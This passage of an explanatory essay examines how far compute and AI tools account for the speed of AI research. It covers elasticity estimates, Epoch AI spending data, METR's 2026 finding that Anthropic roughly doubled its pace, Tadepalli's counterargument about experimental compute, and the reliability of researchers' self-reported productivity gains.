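The formula treats compute as the only input to research, an assumption that is easier to defend if labs spend much of their compute on experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. About $500 million of the R&D compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion, two thirds of the whole compute budget, went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

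GPT-4.5 had the largest final training run. Epoch AI assumed it used 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. The run used a small part of the budget but lasted three to five and a half months, so a stage's share of a project's spending can be very different from its share of the critical path.

The figures for total spending came from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, and so included projections for the last months of the year. But two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern:

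| Company | R&D compute spending in about a year | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the computation, because GPUs sit idle more often during experiments. Companies behind the frontier might also need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't.

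Heavy spending on experiments shows that labs value them, but not that extra researchers would be useless without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of their formula that includes researchers and gives labour twice the weight of experimental compute. In that version, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still raises capability directly, and because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute.

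### Can researchers replace compute?

That version of the formula also fixes in advance how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a lab that minimises its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research.

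Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data on wages, compute prices, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got 2.58 with one model, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes, and −0.10 with another. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

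The two models count compute differently. The model that gave 2.58 counts raw calculations. These became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs responded by using so much more compute per employee that its share of their costs grew, as happens when buyers can replace an expensive input with a cheap one.

The model that gave −0.10 counts experiments nearly as large as the leading AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Labs kept paying for the experiments anyway, which suggests that they could not replace them with more researchers.

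The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied OpenAI's reported 2024 ratio, a third as much spent on research compute as on training compute, to every company and year. That fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's split implies a very different ratio, with nine times as much spent on other R&D as on final runs. Changing the ratio by the same amount for every company and year would not affect either estimate, but a ratio that changed over the years could distort both.

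The difference matters most for large changes in compute. In Whitfill and Wu's production function, compute K and labour L produce research effort

(γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Let γ = ½, so that both inputs have the same weight, and let a lab start with K = L = 1. If its staff stays the same and its compute changes, research runs at these multiples of its old pace:

| Compute | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0 |
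|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Twice | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Ten times | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

With equal weights, the table also applies when labour changes and compute stays the same. Ten times as many researchers would make research 4.6 times as fast if they can readily replace compute, and no faster if they can't.

### AI systems as researchers

A tenfold increase in labour is realistic if AI systems can do the research. Whitfill and colleagues excluded the possibility that such systems could keep speeding up progress without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this would happen. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating on its own only if this loop is strong enough to offset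 the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the strength of the loop as the product of three numbers. The first, the return to research effort, was about 1, because they estimated that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripled each year. The second, the response of capability to better algorithms, was about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third, the gain in research effort from one more point on the index, was unknown. The product exceeds 1 only if this gain is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

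To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models 16 points apart. AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit when the earlier model came out, and Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues thought the engineers had probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may be lower. But they also thought the benefit was rising, and did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

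Their calculation suggests that as of September 2026, progress still depended on adding compute or people, as Whitfill and colleagues had assumed. A shortage of compute could also limit AI systems that do research, because they run on it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The share was therefore at most 1% at the start. If it keeps rising, coding tools and experiments will compete for the same GPUs, and slower compute growth will restrict both.

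### Four times the compute for twice the pace

The research elasticity is the percentage by which research speeds up when research compute rises by 1%. Two papers from November 2026 assume an elasticity of one half, so the pace rises with the square root of compute, and a lab needs four times the compute to work twice as fast. The σ = 1 column in the table above follows the same rule. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote both papers and did not estimate the figure, so they are not independent evidence for it.

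*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab's total compute doubles every six months, and AI models speed up the research as they improve. At full speed, with half of the lab's compute going to research on better models, the period lasts 18 months. Cutting that share to a quarter lengthens it to 22.1 months.

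The delay is short because the lab's compute keeps growing. Let T be the number of months the lab needs and m its research compute as a multiple of the full-speed amount. With an elasticity of one half, the square root of compute doubles every 12 months, and Gan's equation for the finishing date becomes

2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1)/√m.

The same equation, adjusted for other elasticities, gives these finishing dates:

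| Research compute | Elasticity ¼ | Elasticity ½ | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times | 13.6 months | 11.2 months | 8.8 months |
| Unchanged | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Half | 20.6 months | 22.1 months | 23.4 months |
| A tenth | 27.5 months | 33.1 months | 36.9 months |

At an elasticity of one half, a lab with a tenth of the compute starts at about a third of the normal pace but finishes only 15 months late. By the trend-shift formula, its compute is always 20 months behind, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings of six months each. In this model, the delay cannot exceed 20 months at any elasticity. If compute stopped growing, the same lab would fall much further behind.

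As compute grows, a lab also needs a smaller share of it to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a lab starting a year late would have four times as much compute at each stage, so it could follow the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

Better estimates of σ and the research elasticity would need data that labs rarely publish. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both.

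Such a survey could distinguish perfect complements from the other cases, but could hardly distinguish σ = 1 from σ = 2.58. In the first table, doubling compute makes research 1.4 times as fast if σ = 1 and 1.5 times as fast if σ = 2.58, and few managers could judge their own progress that precisely. It would be better to ask how fast their research would go with a tenth of the compute. About half the current pace would point to strong substitutes (σ = 2.58), a third to σ = 1, and a tenth to perfect complements.

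## Anthropic in 2026: dividing a faster pace between AI tools and compute

In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, mainly because its researchers worked with AI tools. Karthik Tadepalli replied that much of the speedup came from the compute the researchers used to test their ideas. The disagreement is partly about missing data and partly about how to divide credit when one input leads a lab to buy more of another.

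### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. The team also saw scores for unreleased models. It did not have unrestricted access to those models or to internal systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

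Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
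| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 fits poorly with the headline. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that the public models alone would fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, and that adding recent unreleased ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

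Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

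Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR wrote that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both directly relevant to the role of hardware.

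### A later start with reinforcement learning

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, which would explain its faster pace without AI tools. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the leading score on the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived. The blogger attributed that acceleration to OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025.

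Nobody credited coding tools with the 2024 change, because the tools weren't good enough yet. The index can't show what caused the later change, since both explanations predict a steeper line from late 2025. But a lab can adopt reinforcement learning only once, while AI tools keep improving, so a continued rise in pace would favour METR's explanation. METR may have had better evidence than this, but its reasons for the 80% are among the material Anthropic removed.

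### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR's figure leaves out a predictable response by the company, which is to expand its experimental compute as its researchers become more productive. Researchers whose tools write code for them have more ideas ready to test, and every test needs compute, so a lab in that position has a strong incentive to add more.

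METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute. Its only comment on *experimental* compute was that it saw no significant bottleneck there over the next twelve months, according to a summary of Tadepalli's post in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026). Tadepalli thinks METR is right about this because Anthropic can simply add more. The interviews give the argument some support. One employee described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

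To divide the credit, Tadepalli used a production function by Ryan Greenblatt, which appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Here progress is the pace at which a lab improves its algorithms, labour is how fast its staff work, and compute is what they have for experiments. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so each input can partly replace the other. Starting from a pace of 1:

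- If labour doubles and compute stays the same, the pace rises to 2^0.55 = 1.46.
- If compute doubles and labour stays the same, it rises to 2^0.45 = 1.37.
- If both double, it rises to 1.46 × 1.37 = 2.

Because both inputs grow by the same factor, Tadepalli splits the credit by the exponents, 55% to AI and 45% to compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

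Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement, and considers two quite different pairs somewhat plausible. They change the answer a lot:

| Exponents (labour, compute) | Pace if only labour doubles | Labour needed to double the pace alone | AI's share of the acceleration | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.62 | 2.7× | 56% | 24% |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 1.46 | 3.5× | 44% | 36% |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.23 | 10× | 24% | 56% |

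An exponent of 0.9 for labour would preserve most of METR's figure. Tadepalli replies that, by Epoch AI's estimates, AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. Under a formula of this type, a lab that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent, so labour's exponent should be below one half. This is a reasonable argument against 0.9 but weak evidence for choosing between 0.55 and 0.3, because labs buy compute years ahead and may not have the cheapest mix of inputs at any given moment.

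### If extra compute is expensive or late

The claim that both inputs expand evenly assumes that each additional GPU-hour costs the same as the last. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, since Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. If the price rises, the company will expand its experiments less, and AI's share of the credit for the faster pace will increase.

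Suppose the cost of one more unit of compute is multiplied by m each time the lab doubles its research compute. Suppose also that the lab keeps buying until the next unit costs more than the progress it brings is worth, and that each unit of progress is worth the same. If labour becomes K times as productive, compute then grows by a factor of K^x, where

x = 0.55/(0.55 + log₂ m),

and AI's share of the joint gain is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.45x). With K = 2:

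| Cost of the next unit after each doubling | Compute | Pace | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.00× | 2.00× | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 1.40× | 1.70× | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.23× | 1.60× | 81% | 64% |
| 4 times as high | 1.16× | 1.57× | 85% | 68% |
| No more compute available | 1.00× | 1.46× | 100% | 80% |

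Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for about 80% of the joint gain only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which matches the third row. If labour and compute replace each other less easily than in Greenblatt's formula, as the interviews suggest, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

Slow delivery has the same effect as a high price. If the lab has made only half of the adjustment it wants after a year (x = 0.5), AI's share of the joint gain is 71%. The share reaches 80% if the lab has made less than a third. Tadepalli doubts that a company that must think about its compute allocation every month would adjust so slowly, which is fair for GPUs it already has. But new data centres are slow to build, and every GPU moved to research stops serving customers or training the next model. A share between the first row and the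 third therefore seems more likely than either extreme.

This analysis infers what Anthropic bought from what it had reason to buy. Research compute was already growing, and that growth helped sustain the old pace, so compute contributed to the faster pace only if it grew faster than before. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that compute is currently growing threefold a year. If compute for experiments was previously growing at that rate, it would have had to reach 1.7 times the trend, growing about 5.2-fold in the year, to account for the 36% of a doubling attributed to it. If it grew fourfold, it would have raised the pace by only 14%.

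Growth on that scale is possible. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says that Anthropic's revenue is growing about tenfold a year and that more revenue means more money for compute. Anthropic's internal records would show whether growth on that scale happened. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. Researchers could test Tadepalli's assumption with a few years of such figures, provided the figures separate experiments from final training runs.

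### Credit when one input prompts the other

Even with complete records, the 80% and the 44% could both be right, because they can answer different questions. Take the simple case in which AI tools double labour, the lab responds by doubling its research compute, and the pace doubles. There are several ways to remove an input and see what is left:

| What is missing | Pace | Share of the gain lost |
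|---|---|---|
| The tools, and the compute the lab bought because of them | 1 | 100% |
| The tools only | 1.37 | 63% |
| The extra compute only | 1.46 | 54% |

The shares in the last two rows add up to 117% because each input makes the other more useful. Tadepalli's 55 to 45 split avoids this double counting, but it is a convention for dividing the gain and doesn't describe what would happen if either input were missing.

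The first row suits the question of how AI has changed the pace of research, and METR's judgement may be of this kind. The last row matters to anyone who controls the supply of chips. In the example, a cap on research compute would have held the pace to 1.46, which is why Tadepalli thinks the argument favours regulations that restrict research compute. The last row also corresponds to the earlier cases of GPUs and research time, where the question was how a project would have gone with less hardware and everything else unchanged.

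If Anthropic's revenue would have led it to buy the extra compute anyway, removing the tools in the first row would leave the pace at 1.37 instead of 1. But much of that revenue comes from selling AI coding tools, so without them Anthropic might have been able to afford less compute. The tools also run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments, so part of what these calculations count as labour is also hardware.

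### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

A month after METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that labs use this measure to set limits on their progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

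These statements concern different uses of compute. The first compares better algorithms with larger training runs as direct causes of a better model. The second concerns the compute needed to find better algorithms. A lab could train every model on the same number of GPUs for years, get large gains from new methods, and still need many GPUs to discover those methods.

Both can be true under Greenblatt's estimates. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Splitting the two thirds in proportion to the exponents attributes 37% of progress to labour and 30% to experimental compute. Algorithms then account for most of the progress, as Kaplan wrote, but compute is a larger input than labour, because training runs and experiments together account for 63%. With exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, compute's total would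 still be 53%.

Gundlach and colleagues' work on the Transformer suggested that algorithmic progress also depends partly on the size of training runs. Estimates of this progress are very uncertain, and relaxing some of their statistical assumptions could change some of them by close to a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Kaplan's account fits METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration. It doesn't help decide between METR and Tadepalli, because both attribute the acceleration to better algorithms and disagree only about what produced them.

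### Researchers' estimates of their own speed

In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the median respondent said AI had multiplied their output by four. By the autumn, informal reports put the gain at about twelvefold, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Cotra found that the higher figure agreed surprisingly well with METR's. If capabilities improve twice as fast overall and the growth of training compute hasn't changed, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and compute have equal exponents, labour must have risen fourfold to ninefold, the square of that speedup. Cotra raised this to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find.

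But the squaring assumes that experimental compute stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic expanded it in step with labour, as Tadepalli supposes, researchers two to three times as productive would have been enough to start the acceleration, and twelve times would be a large overestimate. So the self-reports can't confirm METR's result without data on how much experimental compute grew.

Kwa tried a more objective method, based on the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, a formula like Greenblatt's gives a gain of 8^0.5 = 2.83. Some of the new code is probably more verbose. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they had AI, though with a wide margin of error. Correcting for that,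 and for AI helping most with unimportant code, lowers the gain to about 2. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5.

| Estimate | How it was obtained | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Survey, median answer | 4× |
| Greenblatt, on the tools of about that time | Judgement | About 1.55× |
| Kwa, mid-2026 | Volume of code | About 2.5× |
| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | Informal reports | About 12× |
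| Cotra, November 2026 | Worked back from METR's doubling | About 10× |

Some of the spread reflects better tools, and some comes from different interpretations of the question. Greenblatt means a gain equal to everyone at the company working faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. An employee who would need four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI could truthfully answer "four", although many of those tasks may not have seemed worth doing before. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

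The best reason for caution is METR's trial of early 2025. Experienced open-source developers did tasks with or without AI tools, assigned at random. Afterwards, they believed that AI had cut the time they needed by about 20%, but it had increased it by about 20%.

The tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR has struggled to repeat the measurement. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but judged the data an unreliable signal of the current effect (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Kwa explains that developers by then wanted to use AI so much that METR could no longer run a proper randomised trial. If the people who gain most refuse to work without the tools, the trial will underestimate the gain. In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers reported being about twice as fast on average. A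 real speed-up by 2026 is very likely, since hardly anyone at these companies still writes much code by hand, but estimates of its size now rely mostly on self-reports, which the first trial gave good reason to distrust.

### Recollections about GPUs

The trial is also relevant to what researchers remember about GPUs, but it hardly affects the evidence from training times, because computers record when a run starts and ends. When Dahl and colleagues at Microsoft wrote that a four-day run would have taken about three months without a GPU, they could work from a speed-up measured on their own machine. The baseline might have been poor, but they didn't have to judge the time by feel. The gains were also so large that researchers are unlikely to have mistaken a slowdown for a speed-up.

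Claims about whole projects are less reliable. Few people did the same project twice, once on each kind of hardware, so anyone who says that GPUs halved the time to a result is comparing a project they remember with one they imagine, as METR's developers were. People can easily notice a shorter turnaround time many times a day, but they may be less likely to remember the weeks they spent converting code for the GPU, or the reading and planning that took as long as ever.

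The developers in METR's study overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If researchers made an error of the same size, a project they remember as twice as fast was about 1.3 times as fast. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to GPUs, and memories of work done ten or fifteen years ago could be less accurate than judgements made the same day.
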